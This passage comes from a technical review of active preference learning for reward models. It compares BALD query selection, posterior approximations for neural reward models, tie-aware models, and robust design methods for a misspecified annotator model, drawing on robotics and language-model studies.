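In the other variant, the learner wasn't given the shape of the response curve. It fitted the noise as a mixture of three Gaussian distributions, while the simulated people's answers still followed the logistic curve with β = 10. This barely affected the learner that used undecided answers, but it slowed the other two. One likely reason is that reports of indifference contain no noise in this model, so they stay just as informative when the learner has to estimate the noise.

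The flexible curve could in principle also represent an annotator who lapses. One of the three Gaussians can have a standard deviation as large as 5, while margins never exceed 1, so that component can be close to a coin flip at every margin. None of the simulated people lapsed, so the experiment doesn't test this.

### Ties, and how people use the extra answer

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two versions of Bradley–Terry that allow ties, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967 and by Davidson in 1970. Rao and Kupper's model has the same form as the "about equal" formula that Bıyık and colleagues used for robots. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024) also uses this form, for judges who cannot tell which of two districts has more honour-based abuse. Davidson's model makes the probability of a tie proportional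 to the geometric mean of the two options' chances of winning.

In both models, a tie is likely only when the margin is small, so neither represents conflict separately. With β = 10 and δ = 1, the "about equal" formula gives a 44% chance of a tie for both the pair (0.1, 0), which left the person in the earlier example indifferent, and the pair (0.9, −0.8), which left them conflicted. The learner with a single "can't decide" answer did well without data on whether people were indifferent or conflicted, but its response model still included both causes, so its results don't show that an ordinary tie model would do as well.

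Models that allow ties help when the data contain ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, reports that plain Bradley–Terry often gives tied pairs sizeable margins, while a version that allows ties keeps those margins close to zero. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also found benefits for language models, but it had no preference data in which people had marked ties.

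A second study by McElfresh and colleagues tested whether people's indecision depends only on the margin. It gave 132 people 40 random pairs of patients each, again with a coin flip as the third answer. Twenty-six people never chose the coin flip. The researchers fitted several models of indecision to the answers of each of the other 106. The usual assumption, that people are undecided when the options are too close in value, fitted best for 29 of them. For 22, the best fit was a model in which people are undecided when both patients seem deserving. For 30, it was a general-purpose neural network, which doesn't show why people hesitate.

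The same study tested a strict form of conflict, in which people are undecided unless one patient is better in every respect. That model was not the best fit for any participant. This doesn't rule out conflict as Flanigan and Si define it, which they describe as a mixture of the "too close" and "both deserving" explanations. They haven't fitted their own model to people's answers. Their direct evidence comes from 20 interviews in which people each talked through three kidney decisions. They found signs of indecision in 18, but they counted hedges such as "probably" and "I guess", which many people use when they have already made up their minds.

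People also differ in how readily they use a third answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the specialists who compared paintings declared ties in anywhere from 0% to 25.7% of their answers, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suspect that the specialists who declared more ties were hiding real differences in quality. A learner would therefore need separate thresholds for each person, but these would not correct for someone who chooses "can't decide" to finish sooner.

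*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models the option of a coin flip in the same kind of decision, and they chose it far less often than people did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "Both patients are too similar" made little difference. A developer who replaces human annotators with a language model would therefore collect few answers that express indecision.

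## Does BALD still help when the reward model is a neural network?

Most of the learners so far had only a handful of weights, and a computer can easily sample from a posterior over five weights. Neural reward models have thousands to billions of parameters. Zhou and Biyik score simulated robot movements with a small network of two hidden layers with 64 units each, which has about 5,400 parameters for a robot whose state consists of 17 numbers. Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible setting of these parameters, and a grid with only ten values per parameter would have 10^5,400 points. A Gaussian approximation has a covariance matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, which means 29 million entries for this network and about 49 billion billion for a model with 7 billion parameters.

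BALD's sampled estimate, though, uses only the probabilities pᵢ that plausible reward models give to an answer, not the models' parameters. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections, for example, changes the parameters but none of the predictions. A substitute for the posterior over parameters can therefore be inaccurate and still rank queries well, as long as its samples give different probabilities to answers that the evidence leaves uncertain.

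### What the substitutes measure

#### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks, often five, that start from different random weights and train on the same answers or on random subsets of them. The learner treats each network as one draw from the posterior. Disagreement among the networks measures how much the fitted reward depends on randomness in training, so it is only a rough guide to how uncertain the reward remains given the answers.

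If the answers so far fit margins of 2 and −2 equally well, the query should score 0.47 bits at β = 1. But if all five networks in the ensemble happen to settle on 2, each gives the first option a probability of 0.88 and the score is zero. The learner attributes the remaining 12% to annotator noise, so BALD assigns no value to asking. An overstated β causes a similar error by making a question look settled after one answer, but an ensemble can cause it even when the response model is exactly right.

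Networks can also agree by chance. When 80% of the posterior favours the first option, five networks drawn independently from it all favour that option about a third of the time.

Networks that start from the same language model are especially likely to agree. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained model, giving each member a new final layer and its own random half of the data. In tests with an artificial annotator whose answer probabilities were known, the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's actual error was at most 0.36. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated against human answers, so the total uncertainty was about right, but the division of that uncertainty into ignorance and noise, which BALD uses, was unreliable.

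If the networks understated the spread of the margin by the same factor on every query, BALD would still rank the queries in the same order, because for small spreads the score is proportional to the variance of the margin. The ranking goes wrong when the networks share a guess on some queries and differ on others.

#### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, during training and again during prediction, and treats each random pattern as a posterior sample. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, apply it to the last layer. If cᵢ is what unit i contributes to the margin, and dropout removes 30% of units and scales up the rest to compensate, then

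Var(Δ) = (0.3/0.7) Σ cᵢ²

The number of answers doesn't appear in this formula. More data can change the spread only by changing the contributions.

If one unit adds 3 to the reward difference between two replies and another subtracts 3, the replies are exactly tied. Even after thousands of answers have established the tie, dropout sometimes removes one unit and leaves the other, so the query scores 0.38 bits when its true score would be close to zero. The learner could keep asking about a trade-off it has already measured.

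#### A Gaussian around one solution

The Laplace approximation trains a single network, measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, and fits a Gaussian that is narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply. Its samples are reward models close to the trained one that fit the answers almost as well. It misses very different solutions that fit equally well. The spread comes entirely from the prior in directions the answers don't constrain.

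For a large network, even the curvature takes too much computation and memory to compute and store. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) computes it only for the final layer, which has about 512 parameters and needs a matrix of 262,144 entries. This treats everything below the final layer as known. If two replies differ only in ways that don't change the lower layers' output, their margin is zero in every sample and BALD never selects the pair.

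The assumed response model also affects the width of this Gaussian. Under Bradley–Terry, each answer adds β²p(1 − p) times the squared feature difference to the curvature. On near-ties, assuming β = 10 instead of 1 makes that contribution a hundred times larger. If the answers outweigh the prior, the Gaussian is a tenth as wide.

Another option is to sample the last layer's weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This drops the Gaussian assumption but still ignores uncertainty in the lower layers.

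#### A low-dimensional subspace

Zhou and Biyik let the whole network vary, but only in 200 directions. They first train it on eight labelled queries and save 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. They then find the main directions in which the parameters moved and write

θ = Az + θ*

where θ* is the final snapshot, the columns of A are the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The learner keeps a Gaussian over z and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a method that replaces the response curve with a straight line around the current estimate. It can then draw as many reward models as it likes. The samples can't disagree about anything outside those 200 directions, and the single Gaussian can't represent two separate explanations of the answers.

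The filter also changes the response model used in the update by giving every answer the same noise variance, 0.07. Under Bradley–Terry, the variance is 0.25 on a tie and 0.02 when the model assigns one answer a probability of 98%. Compared with an exact update, the filter gives too much weight to answers on near-ties and too little to answers on lopsided pairs. Underweighting lopsided pairs might help with annotators who lapse, since one careless answer to an easy question would distort the reward estimate less.

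### Results with simulated robots

Zhou and Biyik tested all five methods on 12 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded movements. Each run allowed 60 queries from a pool of 150,000, and the researchers repeated every run 12 times. The table shows how well each method predicted held-out answers during learning, measured by the area under the log-likelihood curve. The first two columns of figures are relative to the subspace method with BALD.

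| Posterior | BALD queries | Random queries | Gain from BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Last-layer sampling | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble of five | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Laplace | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| Dropout | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.02 |

The gains from BALD for the subspace method and dropout are too small to distinguish from zero. The ensemble gained most from BALD, but it still did worse than the subspace method with random queries. On these tasks, a developer using an ensemble would have gained more by switching to the subspace method than by choosing queries with BALD. The subspace method was also about five times as fast as the ensemble.

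BALD was still the best of the three selection rules. The other two, predictive entropy and prediction variance, did no better than random selection with either the subspace method or last-layer sampling.

Shin and colleagues had found a similar difference between ensembles and dropout. On the five tasks they considered suitable for testing reward learning, they compared the behaviour learned after a few rounds of queries. BALD with an ensemble beat random queries on three tasks, and BALD with dropout beat them on none. Counting the ensemble's votes beat random queries on four. Their simulated annotator never made a mistake, so there was no noise for BALD to avoid, which may be why counting votes was enough. With only three runs per task, the exact counts don't mean much.

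In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, robots trained on different reward models performed about equally well, even though some of the models predicted the answers better. This may be due more to the tasks than to the rewards. Shin and colleagues set every reward to zero or to the same constant in 17 D4RL tasks, and in 12 of them the robot still came within 20%, by their measure, of one trained on the true reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves a language model.

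### Why batches fill up with near-copies

Annotators for language models work in parallel, and retraining after every answer would be impractical, so the learner picks a batch of queries using one posterior. Similar queries have similar BALD scores, so when one ranks near the top, its near-copies do too.

A repeated query adds less information than its score, as in the earlier example of asking query B twice. For the large trade-off, a second copy adds only 0.090 bits instead of 0.870, so a query about an unrelated feature would be more useful even if it scored 0.1 bits.

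Melo and colleagues found that BALD selected batches with repeated posts when choosing from a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The training set has 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct posts, and about 70% of the posts in a BALD batch were distinct.

The direct solution is to score the whole batch by the mutual information between θ and the full set of answers. Each extra query doubles the number of possible answer patterns, so a batch of ten has 1,024 and a batch of 100 has more than 10^30. Building the batch greedily reduces the computation, but Melo and colleagues still consider it impractical at this scale. Another approach needs less computation: it draws queries at random, with higher-scoring queries more likely to be chosen. This makes the batch less likely to fill with near-copies, but it still depends on the ensemble's estimate of what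 is uncertain.

Their own method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety. It represents each prompt x (here, a post to summarise) as a point in the language model's internal space and ranks queries by

BALD score + w × [ log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d ]

D(x) is twice the distance from the prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour, so it is large where prompts are sparse. n(x) counts the prompts already chosen within half of D(x), d is the number of dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The weight w sets how much variety matters. The bracket tracks the entropy of the chosen prompts, which measures how widely they are spread. Each time the learner picks a prompt, n(x) rises for its neighbours, which lowers their priority for the next pick. The BALD scores stay the same until the batch is complete, so the extra computation is small.

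The variety term uses neither the answers nor the response model, so a wrong R can't distort it. But it favours unusual prompts, and Melo and colleagues warn that it could pick nonsensical ones if they are scattered widely through the space.

With an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer human answers than random selection on the Reddit comparisons and 68% fewer on news summaries, which the learner never trained on. BALD alone beat random selection on the news summaries but not on Reddit. Larger language models, with 70 and 140 billion parameters, didn't help BALD, while BAL-PM still needed 31% to 33% fewer answers.

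*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* reports an earlier failure on the same Reddit data. It trained a 417-million-parameter model on 4,096 human answers and found that neither uncertainty sampling nor two ensemble-based rules beat random selection. The similarity of the networks in the ensemble is a more likely cause than near-copies among the queries, because each query was the best of 16 random candidates, which makes many near-copies unlikely. Choosing from only 16 candidates also limits how much any rule could gain.

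That failure was a surprise at the time. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had used a similar ensemble method to train agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, and it had improved efficiency on about three quarters of the tasks. Their networks didn't all start from one pretrained language model.

### Recent results with language models

The largest recent comparison used a language model with 8 billion parameters. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule then picked two replies for a language-model judge to compare. The researchers trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. They also fine-tuned the language model directly on the preferred and rejected replies, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows the improvement in benchmark scores,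 which run from 0 to 1.

| How the two replies were chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain answer | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DRTS: one reply likely to be good, one likely to be bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaQwen: always a large model against a small one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax is the closest of these to BALD, but it doesn't subtract the expected noise. It did worse than random selection for fine-tuning and slightly better for the reward model, but by less than the 0.02 that the researchers treat as meaningful. Rules that favored pairs with a large gap in quality did much better. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way were enough to beat 60,000 random ones.

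This looks like evidence against choosing informative questions, since BALD gives low scores to pairs with an obvious winner, but the information in the answer may hardly matter for fine-tuning. DeltaQwen assumes that the larger model's reply is better, so it never asks the judge anything, yet it gave the best fine-tuned model. A pair can show a language model the difference between good and bad writing even if everyone could have guessed the verdict. The reward-model results are more relevant to BALD. DeltaQwen did far worse than random there, but DeltaUCB still beat InfoMax by 0.042. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large gaps give less noisy labels.

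*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that also favours large gaps, and found no consistent improvement in how often judges preferred the trained model. The study fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of their own replies, with new replies generated throughout training. The rule chose the prompts on which the model's replies were most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. Each round took about 20 times as long, though the rule did seem to prevent occasional collapses in general ability in the weakest model. Melikidze and colleagues may have seen different results partly because they could pair a strong model with a weak one, while replies from a single model probably differ less in quality.

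Cercola and colleagues report a gain for a much smaller model, with 70 million parameters. After training on 1,400 answers from another reward model, it predicted 59.7% of preferences correctly, against 56.1% with random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 answers, it scored 63.5% against 54.9%, but each figure comes from a single run. The score with random pairs was lower with more data, so some of the larger gap is probably luck. The higher-scoring version ignored uncertainty when choosing the second reply in each pair and favoured strong replies instead. The version that chose the second reply purely by uncertainty reached 58.7%.

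None of these three studies tested BALD itself. Together they give little reason to expect that choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone will improve a language model, and they show that the result depends heavily on which replies are available to compare.

### Who gave the answers?

In Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, a program drew every answer from the Bradley–Terry model with β = 7. The learner scored queries with the same formula, so its response model was correct by construction. The ensemble's gain of 0.12 shows what BALD can do with an imperfect posterior and a correct response model. These experiments don't measure how much of that gain would remain if people's answers didn't follow the model.

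The simulated annotators made mistakes on 5% to 15% of pairs, but mostly on near-ties, where the learner expected them. An otherwise perfect annotator with a 10% lapse rate also makes mistakes on 5% of pairs, but on easy and hard questions alike, which misled the learner in the earlier lapse examples. The overall error rate is therefore not enough to judge whether a simulation is realistic.

Simulated answers are still the right way to check the posterior on its own. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* could compare ensemble disagreement with actual error only because the artificial annotator's answer probabilities were known. With human answers, it would have been hard to tell a bad ensemble from a bad response model.

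The recent language-model studies took their answers from reward models and language-model judges. These may not follow Bradley–Terry, so R can be wrong, but they avoid the errors people make when they get tired or skip the reading. They also have biases, which go unnoticed if the same judge evaluates the final result. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, models trained on a weak judge's verdicts could win over 90% of that judge's comparisons while losing more than ten percentage points on standard tests of ability.

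With human answers, the results for BALD are mostly disappointing. When Zhou and Biyik replaced their simulated answers with crowdsourced ones, none of the five methods did better with BALD than with random queries, and none predicted the answers well. They suspect that the crowd workers had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent. It could also be that the response curve was wrong, or that the network needs more than 60 answers to learn what people want from a robot. Shin and colleagues got better results in a pilot with six people. They chose queries by ensemble votes, and the robot learned to reach a goal almost as well as it did with the true reward.

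Melo and colleagues' results help separate these explanations. BALD and BAL-PM used the same human answers, kind of ensemble and Bradley–Terry model, but only BAL-PM beat random selection on the Reddit data. A wrong response model may have hurt both, but it can't be the whole reason BALD failed there, because adding variety was enough to produce a gain.

The effect of a wrong response model could be measured directly by rerunning Zhou and Biyik's simulation with the same networks and pool, but with 10% of the answers replaced by coin flips. One learner's response model would ignore the coin flips, and another's would account for them. Random queries would also do worse with these answers, so the experiment would compare how much BALD's lead over random queries shrinks for each learner. If it shrank much more for the learner that ignores the coin flips, the wrong response model would be the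 cause.

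## Which methods hold up when the response model stays wrong?

Learning β, assuming more noise and letting people report indecision all bring R closer to R*. Some error will remain, and the methods below are meant to limit the damage by changing the update, the choice of queries, or both.

### Weakening the update

The simplest change is to raise the probability of each answer to a power w between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

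posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × P(y | q, θ)^w

This is a tempered update. At w = 1 it is Bayes' rule, and at w = 0 the learner ignores the answer.

In the earlier example, one answer to query A moved a learner that assumed β = 10 from even odds to 148 to 1. Because the real annotator had β = 1, the answer justified odds of only 1.65 to 1. With w = 0.1, the learner's odds become 148^0.1, which is 1.65. The match is exact because A's margins under the two hypotheses are equal and opposite, and for such a query a power of 0.1 has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

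Query B has no such symmetry, and the same power works badly there. A correct answer should nearly double the odds on θ₁, but the tempered learner raises them by only 7%. A slip should cut the odds by a factor of 28, but the learner cuts them by a factor of 51. After nine correct answers and one slip, the odds should be 16 to 1 in favour of θ₁, but the learner puts them at 27 to 1 against.

Raising the likelihood to a power can't fix this, because it multiplies every log-probability by the same number and so doesn't change which θ fits the answers best. Starting from even odds, the tempered learner favours the same hypothesis as the untempered one. After 100 answers to B, it still favours the wrong hypothesis for 54% of the annotators who care only about accuracy, though it assigns that hypothesis a lower probability than the untempered learner does.

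The lapse example shows the same limit. After 1,000 answers, the learner estimated the weight at about 1.19, with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the true weight was 2. To bring 2 within two standard deviations, w would have to be about 0.03, which would discard 97% of the evidence and still leave the estimate at 1.19.

*Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) proves a form of consistency for tempered updates under a wrong model, if w, the power to which the likelihood is raised, is below a critical value. When extreme data are rare enough, the result covers generalized linear models, which include Bradley–Terry with a linear reward. But the learner converges only to the best-fitting parameter, and the proof assumes a random sample.

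Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, choose the power w by matching the information one observation would provide if the model were right to the information it provides in practice. In the lapse example, this gives a power of about 0.84, which widens the posterior's standard deviation from 0.070 to 0.076. The posterior's width then roughly matches the real sampling error, but the change does not reduce the much larger bias.

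Tempering slows learning when R is right. If the learner correctly assumes β = 1 and still uses w = 0.1, it needs about 375 answers to A to become 99% sure, instead of about 38 without tempering.

### Replacing the probability with a different loss

Generalised Bayesian inference goes further and replaces the log-probability with any loss function:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−w × loss(y, q, θ))

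If the loss is −log P, this is the tempered update again. Other losses can change the estimate as well as its uncertainty. For example, the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the actual answer under θ never exceeds 1, so with this loss no single answer can rule out a hypothesis.

With this loss and β = 10, a slip on B counts as much as three correct answers. After ten answers, the learner favours the wrong hypothesis for fewer than 0.1% of annotators who care only about accuracy, compared with 17% under the ordinary update. But the error rate for annotators who care only about brevity rises from 0.1% to 5.5%. With the right response model, both rates would be about 1%.

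In the lapse example, fitting with squared error gives a weight of 1.62 on the same equal mix of differences that gave 1.19 earlier. The largest mistakes on lopsided pairs no longer dominate the fit, so lapses distort the weight much less.

Barlas and colleagues mostly use a different loss, weighted score matching, which gives less influence to observations far from the model's predictions. It requires the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the observation. That derivative doesn't exist when the observation is a choice between two replies, so a reward learner would need to use a bounded loss like the one above or raise the likelihood to a power.

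### Mixing in random queries and reweighting

*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) gives a short proof that choosing by information gain can leave a model's error undetected forever. The learner chooses between two experiments. Under its model, the result of the second is noise that doesn't depend on θ, so the second scores zero. The first always scores above zero, because no finite number of observations removes all uncertainty about θ. The learner therefore repeats the first experiment indefinitely and never detects an error that shows only in the second. The two driving clips with identical features are an example of this in reward learning.

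Random queries can expose the error in the response model, but slowly when the revealing comparisons are rare. If 50 of 500 queries are random and one pair in 50 would expose the error, the learner will see one such pair on average, with a 36% chance of seeing none. The paper proposes a more direct search, in which the learner takes a specific change to its model and picks the experiment that would best distinguish the changed model from everything the current one can represent.

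Random queries also make the data more representative. In the lapse example, suppose a fifth of the queries are drawn from the target mix, which has differences of 1 and 3 equally often, and BALD picks the rest. The estimated weight then settles at 1.40 instead of 1.47, and the lasting extra loss falls from 0.007 nats to 0.004. If R is right and BALD's queries are twice as informative as random ones, replacing a fifth of them with random queries loses only 10% of the information. But a developer who trains on the random answers can't also use them as a held-out test.

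Reweighting the answers to match the target distribution, as described earlier, raises each answer's likelihood to its own power and can remove the rest of that loss. This reweighting isn't possible with BALD alone, but if a fifth of the queries are chosen at random, no weight exceeds 5.

However, reweighting can waste most of the data BALD collected. Suppose the target contains two types of query in equal numbers, BALD always picks the first type, and a fifth of all queries are random. The first type then makes up 90% of the data and gets a weight of 0.56, while the second makes up 10% and gets a weight of 5. If all the answers are equally informative, 1,000 weighted answers are about as useful as 360 answers to random queries. In the lapse example, the difference of about 1.6 that BALD selects doesn't occur in the target, so those answers would get a weight of zero. When R is right, reweighting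 has no benefit to offset this loss.

### Scoring queries by the comparisons that matter

A learner can also score a query by how much its answer is expected to reveal about the answers to the target comparisons, rather than about θ. A query that reveals only how much the annotator values humour scores zero if no target pair differs in humour. The developer needs a sample of target pairs, but doesn't need labels for them. For a chatbot, the prompts can come from user logs.

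Learning more about target answers doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Earlier, the query with a feature difference of (1, 3) had a higher BALD score than query A, although asking A led to the right choice between A's two options slightly more often. With A as the only target, (1, 3) still gets the higher new score, at 0.0040 bits against 0.0026. A score for decisions has to measure the loss from choosing wrongly. The method that Du and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena does something like this.

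Neither kind of score corrects R. The learner still uses R to predict the answers, so it will keep giving the driving clips a score of zero, even if they are in the target sample.

### Can one error cancel another?

Tang and colleagues argue that representative data are only part of the solution. They split a learner's squared prediction error on the target distribution into three terms. Write f* for the true function, f̄ for the best approximation that the model class allows, and f̂ for what the learner has fitted. With E as the average over target queries,

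error = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The first term is the misspecification bias, which no choice of data can reduce. The second is the estimation bias, which comes from limited or unrepresentative data. The cross term is positive when the two errors tend to shift predictions in the same direction and negative when they tend to shift them in opposite directions.

In the lapse example, f is the probability of choosing the better option. BALD's weight of 1.47 has a misspecification bias of 0.00102, an estimation bias of 0.00026 and a cross term of −0.00003, for a total of 0.00125. The cross term cancels about an eighth of the estimation bias. It can never cancel more than all of it, because f̄ is by definition the best that the model class can do, so the total can't fall below the misspecification bias.

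#### The selection rule

Their rule, R-IDeA, multiplies three factors:

1. The information gain, which for comparisons is the BALD score.
2. A factor for representativeness, 1 − λ × (new distance / old distance), where the distances run from the set of chosen queries to a target sample, with and without the candidate. The parameter λ sets how much this matters.
3. A factor that rises from 0 to 1 as the gap between the learner's prediction and a rival's grows past a threshold τ. The rival is a second predictor, trained to fit the same answers while staying at least τ away from the first.

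The third factor is meant to find queries where the two errors have the same sign, which the researchers' upper bound on the error treats as favourable training data. They justify it with a theorem that the signs must match when the gap between f̂ and f̄ is large enough, but the theorem is false as stated. Suppose the truth at some query is 0, the best approximation f̄ is 1 and the learner's prediction f̂ is −10. The gap is 11 and the errors have opposite signs. Lowering the prediction further can push the gap above any threshold, and the signs remain opposite. In practice the factor favours queries on which two fits to the same data disagree, which may still be useful.

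#### The tests

None of the three tests involved preferences. In the first, the learner fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve using 10 chosen points. In the second, it located two sound sources from 30 measurements, using the wrong values for the sources' strength and the background noise. In the third, it chose 10 blood-sampling times over 24 hours, using the wrong model of how a drug is absorbed. Tang and colleagues report that R-IDeA predicted better than rules without the third factor.

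That result depends on the settings. R-IDeA did worse than random selection in the drug test with λ = 0.25 and in the sound test with λ = 1. The best τ was 0.5 for the straight line but 10 in one version of the drug test, and the researchers leave open how to choose λ and τ. In the regression tests, R-IDeA's lead over random selection also shrank as the model got worse.

R-IDeA showed no visible loss in performance in these tests when the model was right. Barlas and colleagues, two of whom also worked on R-IDeA, got poorer results with it. Its error on their misspecified drug task was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it off the graph, and it did worse than most methods at locating sources when the model was right.

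#### Using it for comparisons

The first two factors work for comparisons without changes. The decomposition also works if the error is the squared difference between predicted and real answer probabilities. The third factor needs changing because it involves training the rival by squared error on numerical outcomes, whereas two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Like reweighting, the upper bound requires every query to have some chance of being selected.

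If the developer measures error by log loss, the cross term disappears for Bradley–Terry with a linear reward and no limit on the weights. At the best-fitting weights, the prediction errors average to zero when weighted by any feature, so the extra loss is exactly the average KL divergence between the best predictions and the learner's. In the lapse example, that is the 0.007 nats found earlier. The third factor therefore has nothing to cancel in this standard setup, though it could matter for neural reward models.

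### When a more informative experiment does harm

In the Blackwell order, experiment X is more informative than experiment Y if adding noise to X's result could reproduce Y's. A person who updates by Bayes' rule with the right model can then expect to do at least as well with X as with Y in any decision.

*On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that this guarantee fails when the model is wrong, and that the designs ranked as most informative can produce confident errors. For example, a hundred answers to query B rank above the first ten alone, because anyone who has all hundred can ignore the last ninety. But the learner that assumes β = 10 favours the right hypothesis 92% of the time after ten answers and only 73% after a hundred, averaged over both kinds of annotator.

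Tempering has a related drawback even when the model is right. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) proves that with three or more possible states, the only continuous updating rules that always respect the Blackwell order are Bayes' rule and leaving beliefs unchanged. A tempered learner can therefore do worse with a more informative answer than with a less informative one.

Callahan and Catanach propose new axioms for this situation and prove that an existing measure, the expected generalised information gain (EGIG), satisfies them. The measure can be written as

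gain = E log₂ [ learner's new probability of θ / learner's old probability of θ ]

where the average is over the answers that would really occur and over the beliefs about θ that someone with the right response model would then hold. It equals the information that correct updating would provide, minus a penalty for the distance between the correct posterior and the learner's. Unlike the BALD score, it can be negative.

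The table gives the values in bits for one answer, when the learner assumes β = 10 and the annotator has β = 1.

| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| BALD score the learner computes | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Real gain, ordinary update | −1.73 | −0.19 |
| Real gain, tempered update with w = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Real gain, correct update | 0.04 | 0.26 |

With the ordinary update, both queries leave the learner worse off than if it had asked nothing, and the one BALD prefers is much worse than the other.

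Nobody can compute the real gain without knowing R*, so a developer has to name plausible alternatives and average the gain over them. Suppose the developer thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 10, while the learner continues to update with 10. The average gain is −0.40 bits for A and 0.06 bits for B, so the learner asks B. However, a developer who can list the alternatives could usually put them into R and let the learner infer β instead. EGIG is more useful when the alternatives are too complicated to use in every update, or when the developer can't change the software that fits the reward model.

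Callahan and Catanach also derive a second measure, which penalises error in the model instead of error in the inference.

### Choosing and updating with the same caution

The tempered learner in the table gains most from B, but BALD still picks A. Barlas and colleagues address this by building the weaker update into the score. Their Gibbs expected information gain measures how far each possible answer would move the tempered posterior, and weights the answers by their tempered probabilities, averaged over θ and rescaled to total 1. With β = 10 and w = 0.1, A scores 0.044 bits and B scores 0.285, so the learner asks B. This is the right choice for a single answer, but if the learner keeps asking B, the errors build up as before because tempering doesn't change which hypothesis fits best.

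One of the paper's four simulated tasks is about preferences. An agent chooses between two baskets at a time, and the learner has ten questions to learn what the agent values. With w = 0.6, the method had low error when the model was right, when some of the data were outliers, and when the noise did not follow the assumed distribution. This is the closest test to reward learning, though the agent was a program rather than a person.

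The choice of w mattered a lot in the other tasks. In a drug task with w = 0.2, the method did worse than ordinary information gain when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the version with a simple power made worse predictions as more data came in. The researchers chose a different power to suit the difficulties of each task (1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4), and they note that very few methods exist for setting w before data arrive.

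Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree (2023) had already planned experiments around generalised posteriors in *Gibbs optimal design of experiments*. Their method lets the designer specify what data to expect separately from the loss used for updating. Barlas and colleagues regard this separation as incoherent, but it would suit a developer who has a realistic simulator of annotators and a simpler model for fitting rewards.

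#### An adversary with a budget

In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) derive the power from a game. The learner chooses how to pick queries, and an adversary then chooses the true distribution of θ and the answers to minimize the information the learner gains. The KL divergence between the adversary's distribution and the learner's model, averaged over the learner's queries, must stay within a fixed limit. Without this limit, the adversary would make the answers independent of θ, and no query would be informative.

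The learner's best score in this game is Sibson's α-mutual information, which for a comparison is

score(q) = α/(α − 1) × log Σ_y ( E_θ [ P(y | q, θ)^α ] )^(1/α)

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger budget means a smaller α. The score approaches BALD's as α approaches 1, and for α near 1 it is roughly the BALD score minus a penalty for queries whose information gain varies a lot across outcomes. The learner's best update is the tempered one, with w = α. In this account, tempering is the right response to a particular worst case, which is a reason to use the same number in the score and the update.

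The worst-case annotator may be nothing like a real one. For the learner with β = 10 and α = 0.1, the adversary's best choice on query A is an annotator who picks the higher-reward reply 62% of the time, exactly as the real annotator does. On B, the adversary makes people who care only about brevity pick the first reply 99.8% of the time, although both replies are equally brief, so their answers look the same as those of people who care only about accuracy. This uses much less of the budget than making every answer to A random, so A scores 0.24 bits and B only 0.05. The learner asks A, and no smaller α reverses the order.

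The Gibbs score chooses B with the same power, so the two methods can disagree about which query is best. Abdulsamad and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in an A/B test, where the learner divides 100 people between two versions of something. At α = 0.147, their score put everyone in one group, while the Gibbs score put 39 people in one group and 61 in the other. The average error was 0.071 with their score and 0.076 with the Gibbs score, both lower than the 0.106 that each method got at α = 1.

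Their main experiments used an A/B test whose counts varied more than the model allowed and a linear regression with heavier-tailed noise than the model assumed. Each figure is the average error over 10,000 simulations:

| | Random, α = 1 | Random, best α | Chosen, α = 1 | Chosen, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.071 |
| Linear regression | 0.682 | 0.462 | 0.257 | 0.247 |

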